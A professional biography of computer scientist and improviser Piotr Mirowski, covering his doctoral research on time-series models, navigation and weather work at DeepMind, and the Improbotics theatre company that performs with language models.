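# Piotr Mirowski: a professional biography

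## Doctoral research with Yann LeCun, and work at Bell Labs and Microsoft

Piotr Mirowski is a Polish-born computer scientist, actor and theatre director who works in London at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. His research subjects include navigation, weather and climate forecasting, data compression, and studies of creativity with artists, according to his Google Research staff page. Theatre audiences know him from Improbotics, a company in which human improvisers perform with AI. He says the company began using AI in improvised comedy in 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release.

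### From Toulouse to New York

Mirowski attended the Lycée Sainte-Geneviève in Versailles, then studied computer science and applied mathematics at ENSEEIHT, an engineering school in Toulouse, from 1999 to 2002. His first employer was Schlumberger, the oilfield services company, where he started as a trainee in Clamart, near Paris, in 2001. He then moved to its research centre in Cambridge, England, where he worked on neural networks for geological classification. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called parameters, to fit examples. In 2003 he moved to Schlumberger's laboratory in Ridgefield, Connecticut, where he wrote software that recognised features in images of boreholes.

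These dates, and the months given below for later posts, come from Stackforce's *Piotr Mirowski*, a CV-style profile on a recruitment site. His own New York University page lists the same main employers but not the months.

In September 2005 Mirowski began a doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images. In his dissertation, *Time Series Modeling with Hidden Variables and Gradient-Based Algorithms* (2011), he thanked his Schlumberger colleagues for easing the move from "a comfortable engineer's life to that of a starving student". The Stackforce profile dates the end of his studies to December 2010, while the dissertation is dated January 2011 and his own page gives 2011. A defence late in 2010 and a deposit in January would explain the difference. New York University's *Ph.D. Achievements* lists him as winner of the Henning Biermann Prize for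 2008–2009, and the dissertation won an award in 2011.

### Dynamic factor graphs

The dissertation is about time series, which are measurements ordered in time, and how to infer the hidden variables that drive them but are not observed. For example, a biologist can record the activity of thousands of genes every few minutes but can seldom record the proteins that switch those genes on and off. Similarly, an electrode on the brain picks up only an average over millions of cells.

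The existing methods each had a drawback. A model that predicts the next value from a fixed window of past values has no memory beyond the window. Recurrent neural networks carry a memory forward, but the training signal fades after a dozen or so time steps. Hidden Markov models allow only a fixed list of discrete hidden states. Kalman filters and their extensions use continuous states, but they also track the uncertainty of each state, and the mathematics this requires had limited most researchers to fairly simple equations. Mirowski gave up tracking the uncertainty so that he could use a much wider range of equations. He called the result a dynamic factor graph.

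The model has two functions. The dynamics function $f$ predicts the hidden state $z_t$ at time $t$ from the previous $p$ hidden states. The observation function $g$ predicts the measurement $y_t$ from $z_t$. Neither prediction will be exactly right, and the model adds up the squared errors of both into a single score, the energy:

$$E=\sum_t\Big[\alpha\,\lVert z_t-f(z_{t-1},\dots,z_{t-p})\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert y_t-g(z_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

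The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of error counts, and both were 0.5 in the forecasting experiments. A low energy means the hidden sequence fits both the dynamics and the data.

Mirowski used gradient descent to find such a sequence. This method calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. In a minimal example, the previous hidden state is fixed at 1, the dynamics are $f(z)=0.5z$, the observation function is $g(z)=z$, and the measurement is 1. The dynamics predict 0.5 and the measurement corresponds to 1, so the quantity to minimise is $(z-0.5)^2+(z-1)^2$, whose slope is $4z-3$. Starting from $z=0$ with a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves to 0.3, then to 0.48, and settles at 0.75, halfway between the prediction and the measurement.

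In a longer series, later measurements also affect earlier estimates. If a second measurement of 1 follows, the best second state depends on the first, and minimising the whole sum raises the first estimate from 0.75 to about 0.82. A recurrent network that simply runs forward cannot revise an earlier estimate in this way.

Training alternates between two steps. Gradient descent first adjusts the hidden states, with the parameters of $f$ and $g$ fixed, until the energy stops falling. It then adjusts the parameters with the hidden states fixed. In the small example, with $z$ fixed at 0.75, this second step would raise the coefficient in the dynamics from 0.5 towards 0.75. Mirowski ran the two steps on short stretches of the series, typically 20 to 100 points long and taken in random order, making several passes over the data. The procedure is a simplified version of expectation-maximisation,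 a standard statistical method that alternates in the same way but averages over all plausible hidden sequences.

Because Mirowski dropped that average and kept only the single most likely hidden sequence, the answer of 0.75 has no error bar. If two quite different histories explain the data almost equally well, the method returns one of them, and the parameter update then treats that guess as a measured value. Turning energies into probabilities also requires dividing by an integral over every possible hidden and observed sequence, which generally cannot be computed when the functions are nonlinear. Mirowski assumed noise of constant size, so that the divisor does not change and training can ignore it. Gradient descent can also stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Mirowski opened his section on avoiding this with "The author wishes he could write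 an extensive section on the matter", and offered random ordering, careful starting values and repeated runs as workarounds.

In exchange, he could use any functions $f$ and $g$ that had gradients. His forecasting model looked back over eleven hidden states and used a three-layer convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every point along the series.

Mirowski tested the dynamic factor graph on CATS, a noisy series of 5,000 points from a forecasting competition, with 100 values missing in five gaps of 20. The model's error over all five gaps was 3.90, against 4.08 for the competition's best entry, a Kalman smoother. Over the first four gaps, the errors were 2.88 and 3.46. The fifth gap was at the end of the series, so there was no later data to help fill it. If the scores are plain averages, the new model did worse than the smoother there, at roughly 8.0 against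 6.6. That would mean it was better at filling gaps than at forecasting, which is about what one would expect from a method that uses later observations to correct earlier states.

Motion capture suited the model for the same reason. Film and animation studios record movement from markers on a performer's body, and markers drop out of view. Mirowski trained the model on a person walking and turning, then erased about two seconds of data for either the left leg or the whole upper body and had the model reconstruct it. Compared with copying from the most similar recorded frames, the model cut the error from 0.77 to 0.59 and from 0.47 to 0.39 in the two leg tests, and from 1.24 to 0.90 and from 0.80 to 0.48 in the upper-body tests. Nearest-frame copying is a weak baseline, though. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had reported a proportionally similar improvement with a stronger model, but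 used a different normalisation, so the two results could not be compared directly.

Mirowski also applied the method to a harder problem in plant biology. Gabriel Krouk and colleagues at New York University had measured gene activity in the roots of *Arabidopsis*, a small laboratory plant, at seven time points in the 20 minutes after giving it nitrate. The hidden variables represented gene activity without the measurement noise, and the dynamics described which genes influenced which. The team fitted the model to the first 15 minutes and checked its predictions at 20. The model also identified a gene called SPL9 as a possible hub of the network, and when the biologists made plants over-produce it, other genes responded differently to nitrate. That experiment is better evidence than any forecasting score, because many different networks could fit so few time points.

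Mirowski also adapted the model to collections of documents. In one less successful application, he used financial news from 2008 to estimate the volatility of share prices, and the model's hidden variables explained about 28 per cent of the variation. He noted that the previous day's volatility alone explained 99 per cent.

### The language model from AT&T Labs

From May to July 2010, Mirowski interned at AT&T Labs in New Jersey, where he worked on speech recognition with Sumit Chopra, Suhrid Balakrishnan and Srinivas Bangalore. The internship led to the chapter closest to his later work, which included building a language model for the stage. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word given the words before it, and a speech recogniser uses one to choose between transcripts that sound alike.

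The standard kind at the time, the n-gram model, counted how often each word had followed the previous few. Most sequences of five words never turn up even in a large body of text, and the amount of text needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Mirowski built instead on the log-bilinear model of Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton, which represents every word as a list of numbers, 100 of them in his version. The model looks up the lists for the preceding words, combines them through a matrix into a prediction of the next word's list, and scores every word in the vocabulary by how well its own list matches the prediction. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

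$$\bar z_t=C\,z_{\text{context}}+b,\qquad P(w)=\frac{e^{\,\bar z_t\cdot z_w+b_w}}{\sum_v e^{\,\bar z_t\cdot z_v+b_v}}$$

Training adjusts the matrix $C$ and the lists to raise the probability of the word that came next. Words with similar uses end up with similar lists. For example, the nearest neighbours of "marble" included "granite", "velvet" and "bronze". The model looks up each list in a table instead of using the back-and-forth inference of a dynamic factor graph, which would have been too slow for a large vocabulary.

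Mirowski's own contribution was to supplement the model's word inputs with part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), "supertags" that describe a word's grammatical role more fully, and an estimate of the document's topic. The usual measure of such models was perplexity, or uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely words. On Associated Press news, a five-word n-gram model scored 123.2. A version of the log-bilinear model with an extra neural-network layer scored 104.4, and adding tags and topics together lowered that to 96.1. This narrowly beat the best published score of 96.8, although his reimplementation of the plain model had scored noticeably worse than the published 99.0. Supertags helped more, cutting perplexity on *Wall Street Journal* text from 84.9 to 66.7. Forcing words with related dictionary meanings closer together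 in the model brought no clear benefit.

Better perplexity improved speech recognition only slightly. AT&T's recogniser produced 100 candidate transcripts for each recording of television news, and Mirowski's model picked one. Word accuracy rose from 63.7 to 64.6 per cent. Always picking the best candidate would have raised it to only 66.6, so the model achieved about a third of the possible gain. Five years later, Mirowski and Vlachos (2015) summed up the work in *Dependency Recurrent Neural Language Models for Sentence Completion* as "only a small reduction of the word error rate".

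### Seizures, radio signals and search queries

During his doctorate, Mirowski also worked at the university's epilepsy centre from 2006 to 2008, studying whether recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) give warning of a seizure. ML Anthology's index of his papers, *Mirowski, Piotr W*, lists his first on the subject, with Deepak Madhavan and LeCun, in 2007. The method was based on the idea that the way different parts of the brain synchronize might change in the minutes before a seizure. One version used six electrodes inside the skull, which make 15 pairs, and measured every five seconds how closely the signals in each pair moved together. A minute of measurements gives a 15-by-12 grid of numbers. A convolutional network, trained separately for each patient, classified each grid as either shortly before a seizure or far from one.

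On a public database from the University of Freiburg, the method predicted every test seizure without a false alarm in 15 of 21 patients, which beat earlier published results on the data. In a talk at New York University, *Towards Seizure Prediction from EEG*, Mirowski (2010) said there was "still room for improvement" before anyone could build the method into an implant. He planned to add hidden variables that change slowly over time, so that one odd minute would be less likely to set off an alarm.

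In January 2011 he joined Bell Labs in Murray Hill, New Jersey, where he worked with Tin Kam Ho, whom he had thanked in his dissertation "for believing in me and my research". He worked mainly on locating phones indoors, where satellite positioning is poor. The usual approach is to record the strengths of nearby WiFi signals at known places as fingerprints, then match a phone's readings against them. Trea, a patent database, lists a 2013 patent in his name with "KL-divergence kernel regression" in its title. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, so such a method can compare the whole spread of signal strengths at two places instead of just their averages. It can then estimate a position by giving more weight to the places that match best.

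Collecting the fingerprints by walking through a building with a receiver is slow, so Mirowski built robots to do it. They used a camera that records colour and depth for simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a machine builds a map of its surroundings while tracking its own position on it. According to Stackforce, the company sent robots to its engineering centres and the work contributed to three client projects. He also made a version for phones that worked from the owner's pocket. In a separate project, he returned to the subject of his thesis by forecasting electricity use, from a single household meter up to a whole city, partly with hidden-variable models.

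He left Bell Labs in August 2013 and the next month joined Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in London, where he stayed until September 2014. He worked on completing search queries as users type, a language-modelling problem with very short texts, and built a deep-learning prototype for it. According to the profile, which gives no figures, the prototype reached "competitive metrics" and won a Bing Europe hackathon.

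His last paper in this line appeared in July 2015, after he had moved to DeepMind. Mirowski wrote it with Andreas Vlachos of University College London, using a Microsoft Research toolkit for recurrent networks. Such a network normally reads a sentence from left to right, and the word that matters most for a prediction may lie many steps back. Mirowski and Vlachos had it read along the grammar instead. A parser first arranges the sentence as a tree, with the main verb usually at the root and each word hanging from the one it depends on. The network then runs down every path from the root to the tips. In the paper's example the context for "very" consists of "saw", "binoculars" and "strong", and the words in between drop out. The probability of a sentence $S$ with tree $T$ is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given only its ancestors $A(w_i)$ in the tree:

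$$P(S\mid T)=\prod_i P\big(w_i\mid A(w_i)\big)$$

Words near the root lie on several paths, so the calculation counts each of them once.

The test had 1,040 sentences, each with one word missing and five candidates to fill the gap. All five were grammatical but only one made sense, and guessing would score 20 per cent. After training on 522 nineteenth-century novels, ordinary recurrent networks scored about 40 per cent. The tree-reading version scored about 10 points higher, with a best result of 53.5 per cent. The leading models of the time reached about 55 per cent. Giving the network the type of grammatical link between words mostly lowered its score.

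Two findings in the paper limit the conclusions one can draw from it and from the earlier work. After a few passes through the training text, perplexity kept falling but accuracy at choosing the right word levelled off, so perplexity, the measure on which the AT&T model had done best, was a poor guide to performance on this task. The parser also needs the whole sentence before the network can start, so the model could rank completed sentences but could not write one without a tree supplied in advance.

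## Navigation and weather research at DeepMind

Mirowski joined DeepMind, which Google had bought in January 2014, at some point between September 2014, when he left Microsoft, and July 2015. On his Google Research page he describes himself as a member of Raia Hadsell's and Shakir Mohamed's teams. Hadsell, another former doctoral student of LeCun, is the last-named author on his two main navigation papers, and Mohamed is the last-named author on the two weather papers. That position usually goes to the senior researcher.

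In 2019 the Applied ML Days conference listed Mirowski as a Senior Research Scientist in DeepMind's Deep Learning department. By October 2024 he was a Staff Research Scientist, according to *Dr. Piotr Mirowski on Robots, AI & the Theatre* (2024), a lecture notice from Goldsmiths, a London university. In May 2025, Confino's *Why a DeepMind AI researcher thinks there's a connection between business and improv theater* (2025) gave his title as Senior Staff Research Scientist, as did Swansea University when he spoke there that July.

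It is unclear whether Mirowski still works at DeepMind. *Fabula*, a June 2026 paper on a writing tool, lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026). In August, Reuters introduced him only as a visiting researcher at Goldsmiths, in an interview that FBC News published as *The promise and perils of AI in theatre* (2026). He had held a visiting post there alongside his DeepMind job since at least October 2024, so the omission of DeepMind is not evidence that he had left.

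### Learning a maze

Mirowski's best-known early work at DeepMind used reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent is a program. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and sometimes gets a reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return:

$$R_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k}$$

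Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and the discount $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With a discount of 0.99, for example, a reward of 10 points twenty steps away is worth about 8.2 now.

DeepMind's navigation agents used a neural network with two outputs, the policy and a prediction of the return. Training makes a sequence of actions more likely in similar situations if it earns more reward than the network predicted, and less likely if it earns less. But an untrained agent in a large maze may wander for a very long time before it finds a reward, and until then it has almost nothing to learn from.

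*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) dealt with this by giving the agent more to learn at every step. Mirowski and Razvan Pascanu shared first authorship of the paper, which they presented at a conference in 2017. The agent moved through 3D mazes and received a first-person colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, its velocity, and its last action and reward. Apples were worth 1 point, strawberries 2 and the goal 10. After reaching the goal, the agent restarted from a random place and had to find its way back. The goal stayed in the same place throughout training in some mazes and moved between episodes in others, where the agent had to find it first and then remember its location.

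The agent used two stacked LSTMs for memory. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards, which reduces the fading of the training signal common in older recurrent networks. The first LSTM received the image features and the last reward, so that it could associate rewards with places. The second also received the velocity and the last action, and its output determined the policy.

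One extra task was to predict depth at 64 points in the view, sorting each into one of eight distance bands. The other, called loop closure, was to detect whether the agent had returned to within about one square of an earlier position after going at least two squares away. The software calculated the right answers from the simulator's depth data and the agent's velocity, so nobody had to label anything. Both tasks produce an error at every step, whether or not the agent has found a reward. Because they share layers with the policy, reducing that error also pushes those layers towards representing walls, corridors and movement, which the policy needs too. Giving the agent the depth data as an input worked less well than making it predict them.

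The team measured the effect by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns sooner or ends up scoring higher. The table compares the two-LSTM agent without extra tasks to the same agent when it also predicts depth from its second LSTM.

| Maze | Area, no extra task | Area, with depth | Score with depth, as % of expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 60.1 | 104.3 | 125 |
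| Large, fixed goal | 59.9 | 157.6 | 116 |
| Small, moving goal | 45.5 | 71.1 | 91 |
| Large, moving goal | 37.0 | 82.1 | 59 |
| I-shaped, moving goal | 143.3 | 203.5 | not given |

Depth prediction raised the measure by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.6. The scores are averages over the best five of 64 runs with different settings, so they overstate how well every agent in the table typically performed. The evidence that learning loop closure helped is much weaker. In all five mazes, an agent that predicted depth at two points in the network and also learned loop closure did slightly worse than the one that only predicted depth from the second LSTM.

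The fixed-goal mazes were also a poor test of memory, since an agent with no memory reached 83 per cent of the human score in the small one. The mazes with moving goals were more informative. In the small maze, the depth-predicting agent took an average of 14 seconds to find the goal the first time and about 7 seconds to get back to it. In the large maze, the averages were 15.4 and 15.0 seconds, so having found the goal before helped the agent very little. Mirowski and colleagues expected mazes with constantly changing layouts to strain the LSTMs further and suggested adding an external memory. In 2018, Greg Wayne, Mirowski and other colleagues built MERLIN, an agent with such a memory.

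The agent was not explicitly trained to keep track of its position, but a simple classifier could read the position from the agent's memory. In the small moving-goal maze, the classifier picked the correct square from 50 options 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent for an agent with a single LSTM and no extra tasks.

*Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, a 2018 paper in *Nature*, examined how a neural network might represent position. Andrea Banino led the work, and Mirowski was one of more than twenty authors. Mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves. The team trained a recurrent network to track its position from its own movements alone, and units with similar firing patterns emerged without anyone designing them. According to the abstract on Mirowski's Google Research page,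 an agent equipped with this network took shortcuts and outperformed an expert human. This supports the theory that grid cells help animals work out a direct route to a goal, though a network can develop the same pattern as a brain for different reasons.

### Cities without a map

Mirowski next tested whether the approach used in simulated mazes, which have clean walls and a few textures, would work on photographs of real streets. He was first author of the resulting paper, *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018). The team built its environment from Google Street View's 360-degree panoramas, which are about 10 metres apart. They linked neighbouring panoramas into networks of 7,000 to 65,500 locations in London, Paris and New York, covering areas up to 5 kilometres across. The agent never received the map. It received a 60-degree slice of the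 current panorama, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and could turn left or right by a small or large angle or move forward to the next panorama.

The agent acted as a courier. It started at a random place with a random destination. Each time it came within 100 metres of its destination, it received a reward and a new destination, until 1,000 steps had passed. The reward was proportional to the length of the shortest route from where the agent had been assigned the destination, so longer deliveries earned larger rewards and detours did not increase them.

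The agent also needed to know where it was supposed to go. The team chose 644 landmarks across the three cities and described each destination by how close it was to the landmarks on that map. If $d_i$ is the distance in metres from the destination to landmark $i$, the code for that landmark is

$$g_i=\frac{e^{-0.002\,d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-0.002\,d_k}}$$

If there were only three landmarks, at 100, 500 and 2,000 metres from the destination, the code would be roughly 0.68, 0.305 and 0.015, so nearby landmarks get large values and distant ones get values close to zero. The agent has to work out its own position and the direction to travel from the pictures, because the code contains neither. Plain latitude and longitude worked just as well in tests, but the landmark code does not depend on any one map's coordinate system and extends more easily to new areas.

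A courier learns some things that are useful in any city, such as how to follow a street or turn at a junction, and others that are useful in only one, such as which street leads to the river. Mirowski and colleagues separated these two kinds of knowledge in the network. One LSTM, specific to the city, received the image features and the destination code. A second LSTM chose the actions and never received the destination code, so it depended on the first for any information about where to go. The team hoped that the first would learn to turn a fixed location into something like directions. To handle several cities, the agent used a separate city-specific LSTM for each and shared the rest of the network among them. As in the maze work, the team gave the network an extra task, in this case predicting which way the agent was facing.

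A random walk almost never reaches a destination several kilometres away, so training began with destinations within 500 metres and gradually extended the range to the whole area. The agent also earned partial rewards starting 200 metres from the destination and reaching half the full reward at 150 metres. The team kept this zone small because, in a large one, the agent could have followed the rising reward to the destination without learning to use the code.

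The agent learned the task in all three cities, and the version with two LSTMs performed better and trained more stably than the version with one. The number of steps the agent needed grew in proportion to the straight-line distance, as one would expect if it was heading for its destinations rather than finding them by chance. In one London episode it crossed a bridge to reach its first destination, found the second and ran out of time on the way to the third.

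How far this counts as understanding a city depends on how well the agent handles new destinations. To test this, the team withheld a quarter of the possible destinations, in square blocks, during a billion steps of training. The agent could travel through these blocks but never had to deliver there. With blocks about 250 metres wide, its average reward was 655 on the familiar destinations and 567 on the withheld ones, and it failed to reach 11 per cent of the withheld ones. With blocks a kilometre wide, the reward fell from 623 to 164 and the failures rose to 38 per cent. The agent still covered half the distance in about as many steps as with the smaller blocks, 243 against 229. The team thinks it could head for roughly the right area but got lost near the end, where the destination code contained combinations of landmarks that were absent from its training.

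To test whether navigation skills transferred to a new area, Mirowski and his colleagues trained an agent on up to four other parts of Manhattan, then froze its image network and action-choosing LSTM and trained only a new city-specific LSTM on the Wall Street area. The agent did better on Wall Street the more areas it had already trained on. After four, it did about as well there as an agent trained on all five areas together, and only slightly worse than one trained on Wall Street alone. Removing a direct link from the image features to the action-choosing LSTM also improved transfer, although the link had helped when training on one city. Without it, all visual information had to pass through the city-specific LSTM, which perhaps kept the action-choosing LSTM from relying on the look of particular streets.

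This is good evidence that the split worked, but it shows only a modest kind of transfer. The agent still had to learn each new area by trial and error, and all five areas were in Manhattan, so the experiment did not test a move from New York to Paris. The environment was also simpler than a real street, because nothing moved and the agent jumped from one panorama to the next.

Another obstacle is the amount of practice needed. At one step a second, a billion steps would take a robot nearly 32 years. Mirowski co-wrote *Learning Deployable Navigation Policies at Kilometer Scale from a Single Traversal* (2018) with the roboticist Jake Bruce and others. To get around the problem, the team recorded a single pass through more than 2 kilometres of buildings and outdoor areas, and the agent practised on the recording. Because the team had processed the images in advance, an ordinary desktop computer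 could run tens of thousands of steps a second. They also varied the processed images at random so that the agent would not depend on exactly how the route looked that day. The learned policy then worked on the real robot without further training.

### The StreetLearn data

Mirowski also led the release of the Street View environment to other researchers. *The StreetLearn Environment and Dataset* (2019) describes the public version, which covers Manhattan and Pittsburgh. Faces and number plates are blurred in the released images, and people can ask for images to be taken down. Researchers have to apply for the data.

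He had a smaller part in two projects that added language. He co-authored *Learning To Follow Directions in Street View* (2019), in which the agent received driving instructions from Google Maps with small pictures of the places along the way, and the team could test it in neighbourhoods and cities it had not trained on. He was also the last of five authors on Mehta and colleagues' *Retouchdown* (2020), which added 29,000 panoramas to StreetLearn so that others could use Touchdown, a collection of human-written directions through New York. The team checked the new images for personal information and blurred them in the same way.

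### Forecasting rain and compressing the weather

Around 2020 Mirowski began researching weather, a return to time series, the subject of his thesis. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* appeared in *Nature* in 2021. Suman Ravuri led the work, and Mirowski was one of many authors. Nowcasting means forecasting weather over the next hour or two, which is useful for flood warnings and air traffic. The model takes four radar maps of rainfall, covering the past 20 minutes, and generates 18 more, one for every five minutes of the next hour and a half.

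Earlier neural networks for this task produced blurry forecasts because they minimized average error. If a storm might pass either north or south of a town, they would predict faint drizzle on both sides, which would not happen. The new model generates one specific possibility each time it runs, so repeated runs give a range of forecasts. During training, two other networks learned to distinguish generated rain from real radar, one using single maps and the other using whole sequences, while the forecasting model learned to generate rain that they would classify as real. A further penalty kept the average of its forecasts close to the rain that fell.

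Because a blurry forecast can have a low average error, the team also asked more than 50 expert meteorologists to compare the new model's forecasts with those of two competing methods. The meteorologists ranked the new model first for accuracy and usefulness in 89 per cent of cases.

Mirowski was first author of *Neural Compression of Atmospheric States* (2024), a paper on storing weather data. Researchers who train forecasting models or study the climate rely on detailed reconstructions of past global weather, which are so large that few groups can handle them in full. His team trained neural networks to turn each snapshot of the atmosphere into a short code and to rebuild the snapshot from it. They first divided the globe into cells of equal area, because a grid of latitude and longitude crowds its points together near the poles.

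The networks compressed the data by a factor of more than 1,000, taking about a second per snapshot. The average error was small, but compression can smooth away a hurricane and still leave the average error low. The team also checked extreme events and found that the compressed data still contained hurricanes and heatwaves.

AI forecasting has since moved well beyond the next 90 minutes. By August 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's model could forecast tropical cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models could two days ahead. That work does not list Mirowski as an author.

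## Language models in improvised theatre

While studying computer science in Toulouse, Mirowski took up improv, theatre that actors make up on the spot, often from audience suggestions. In New York he belonged to Cherub Improv, a volunteering charity, according to a De Montfort University biography. He also had a part in *The Hunchback of Notre Dame* at the city's 2006 fringe festival. After moving to London he took classes at several improv schools and enrolled part-time at the London School of Dramatic Art. A 2019 symposium biography also lists roles in scripted plays, including *Medea* in 2018.

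Mirowski's idea of putting a language model on stage came from his difficulty, as an actor, with saying the first thing that came to mind. Adults struggle to do this because they have learned to censor themselves, he told Reuters in the interview on FBC News. The language models he was working on predicted the next word "without hesitation". Improvisers try to say the most obvious thing, much as a language model picks likely words. In Youngish Perspective's *IN CONVERSATION WITH*, a 2025 interview, he added that the analogy ends there and that the idea "turned out to be quite a challenge".

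Mirowski first performed with his own model on 24 July 2016, at the Horse & Stables pub in London, according to AI Art Online. That April, Kory Mathewson had done something similar with a chatbot called Pyggy. Mathewson was a doctoral student in Edmonton, Canada, and performed with the city's Rapid Fire Theatre. Mirowski sent him a very long email, and they met in London a few days later. They formed a duo, HumanMachine, and in spring 2017 performed simultaneously in theatres in London and Portland, Oregon, over a video link. They first shared a physical stage that August at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. In 2018 they assembled a larger troupe, Improbotics, although the company often gives 2016 as its starting date.

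### The first A.L.Ex

Mirowski's chatbot was called A.L.Ex, short for Artificial Language Experiment. It was named after Alex, a parrot that scientists had taught 150 words. In his thesis, Mathewson credits Mirowski with the concept and says the two of them built the version they studied.

Pyggy could only reuse sentences from its stored dialogue. Mathewson had collected some of them by letting the public chat with it online, where many visitors taught it rude replies. A.L.Ex composed its replies word by word. Mathewson and Mirowski (2017) explain in *Improvised Theatre Alongside Artificial Intelligences* that they trained it on the English subtitles of 102,916 films, the oldest from 1902. They rejoined lines that subtitlers had split and fixed common errors with about a thousand handwritten rules, which left some 880 million words and punctuation marks. The model's vocabulary of 50,000 words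 covered 99.4 per cent of the text. Because the model worked with whole words and not letters, they could simply delete offensive words.

When an actor spoke, Apple's dictation software turned the speech into text. A stack of four LSTMs, the gated networks that Mirowski also used in his navigation agents, converted the line into numbers. A second stack then wrote the reply one word at a time, choosing each word based on the actor's line, the reply so far and an estimate of the scene's topic, an idea from Mirowski's work at AT&T. Apple's speech software read the reply aloud while a small humanoid robot went through pre-programmed movements. Everything ran on one computer without an internet connection, which made the system easier to use in venues with no internet access, such as pub basements.

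The topic estimate helped A.L.Ex stay roughly on theme. In one early scene, an actor told the robot, which was playing the captain, that their ship was under attack. It replied that it did not want "to stay in the position to get burnt", and later mentioned navigation, violence and death. These replies suited a sea battle but did not make clear what the captain wanted.

Laughter and cheering disrupted the speech recognition. The robot could not detect whose turn it was, so it and the actors interrupted each other. It also had not been trained to build a story. Many scenes therefore turned into a version of an old improv game in which an actor reads out a random line and has to make it fit. The humour came from the actor's efforts to justify what the robot had said.

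Scenes lost energy when an audience volunteer had to pick A.L.Ex's line from a screen. One audience favourite was a therapy session modelled on ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that followed simple rules, so popularity was a poor measure of the language model. Mathewson and Mirowski had no better measure, and said after 25 performances that the conditions varied too much for a quantitative assessment.

### The Cyborg and the guessing game

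The duo also staged versions of the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by its conversation. In one scene, a hidden human supplied the robot's lines. If the performers explained the test first and then showed a second scene with the real AI, nearly everyone could tell which was which. If they gave no warning, about half the audience believed an AI was performing flawlessly. Mathewson and Mirowski (2017) call these observations anecdotal in *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test*. The observations mainly show that theatre audiences tend to believe what performers tell them about the technology.

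The 2018 show replaced the robot with a human. *Improbotics* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2018) describes a cast in which the Cyborg spoke lines from A.L.Ex, the Puppet spoke lines that another improviser typed out of sight, and the other actors made up their own. All the actors wore headphones, and the Cyborg and the Puppet heard their lines in the same synthetic voice over FM radio, so neither the audience nor the other actors knew who was who. The audience voted at the end of the show.

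A human curator also screened the Cyborg's lines. The curator typed a line describing what was happening in the scene, and the model generated ten replies and displayed the four most probable. The curator could send one or more of them to the Cyborg, or reject them all and type something new. The curator was there partly to stop offensive lines, since many of the films were more than half a century old. Because one person chose what the AI contributed and another decided how to say it, the show did not test the model alone.

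Mathewson and Mirowski acknowledge that the test was not difficult for the audience. The Puppet sometimes read typing errors aloud, such as "dessert" for "desert". The median reply took more than two seconds, while gaps in ordinary conversation can be as short as a fifth of a second. Even so, in two of six London shows, some spectators mistook an actor who was speaking freely for the Cyborg. The actors sometimes behaved robotically on purpose, so the confusion was at least partly due to their acting.

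Mathewson and Mirowski surveyed 22 performers in London, Stockholm and Edmonton, and 57 spectators. For comparison, they also surveyed four performers from *Yes, Android*, a Toronto show that used a public chatbot. They found no significant difference between the two systems, but four people are far too few to show whether building their own model was worthwhile. The London cast, which had practised most, felt the most proficient with the system but rated it the least realistic. Several performers said it was more work than acting with a person, and one compared it to "a very new improvisor with strange impulses".

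Actors had often talked over the robot. The Cyborg solved this problem because actors waited for a human colleague to speak, and the Cyborg could skip a line that arrived too late.

### Translation, lockdown and images

Improbotics soon tried other kinds of AI. In *Rosetta Code*, which the company described in a 2020 paper, actors improvised in different languages while software transcribed each line, translated it and spoke it into their ears. During the pandemic, Boyd Branch, a digital media researcher who had joined the company, combined the actors' video feeds into one virtual space so that they could rehearse and perform together from home. In another format, an actor pitched a film while an image generator illustrated or disrupted the pitch.

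In *Artificial Intelligence Improvisation*, a 2023 description of the company, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues say that automatic filters screened the output for inappropriate material before the operators checked it. Ticket sales and occasional corporate workshops paid for the work.

### A month of surveys in Edinburgh

For its largest study, the company gave 26 performances to more than 1,750 people at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe. Branch, Mirowski and colleagues wanted to see whether language models could take part in scenes with several people (*Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre*, 2024). Most chatbots are designed to talk to one person at a time.

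By then A.L.Ex ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, three instruction-tuned models that their developers had trained further to follow requests and avoid unwanted output. A microphone at the front of the stage fed a speech recogniser. An operator added what it could not pick up, such as who was speaking, and could press buttons to make the replies "more snarky" or "more punny". All three models produced a continuous stream of possible lines. A curator with a tablet chose among them without knowing which model had produced each line, and sent the choice to the Cyborg's earpiece. After adjusting for how many lines each model produced, Branch and colleagues found that the curators picked from all three about equally often.

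Earlier versions of A.L.Ex had been funny because they made so little sense, and the newer models' sensible replies seemed to take some of the humour out of the scenes. Mirowski also blames safety training for making the models bland. The company therefore wrote games in which the AI was a character rather than the butt of the joke. In one, the Cyborg went to couples' therapy. In the hardest, it had to get from a job it hated to its dream job while the other actors kept changing roles around it.

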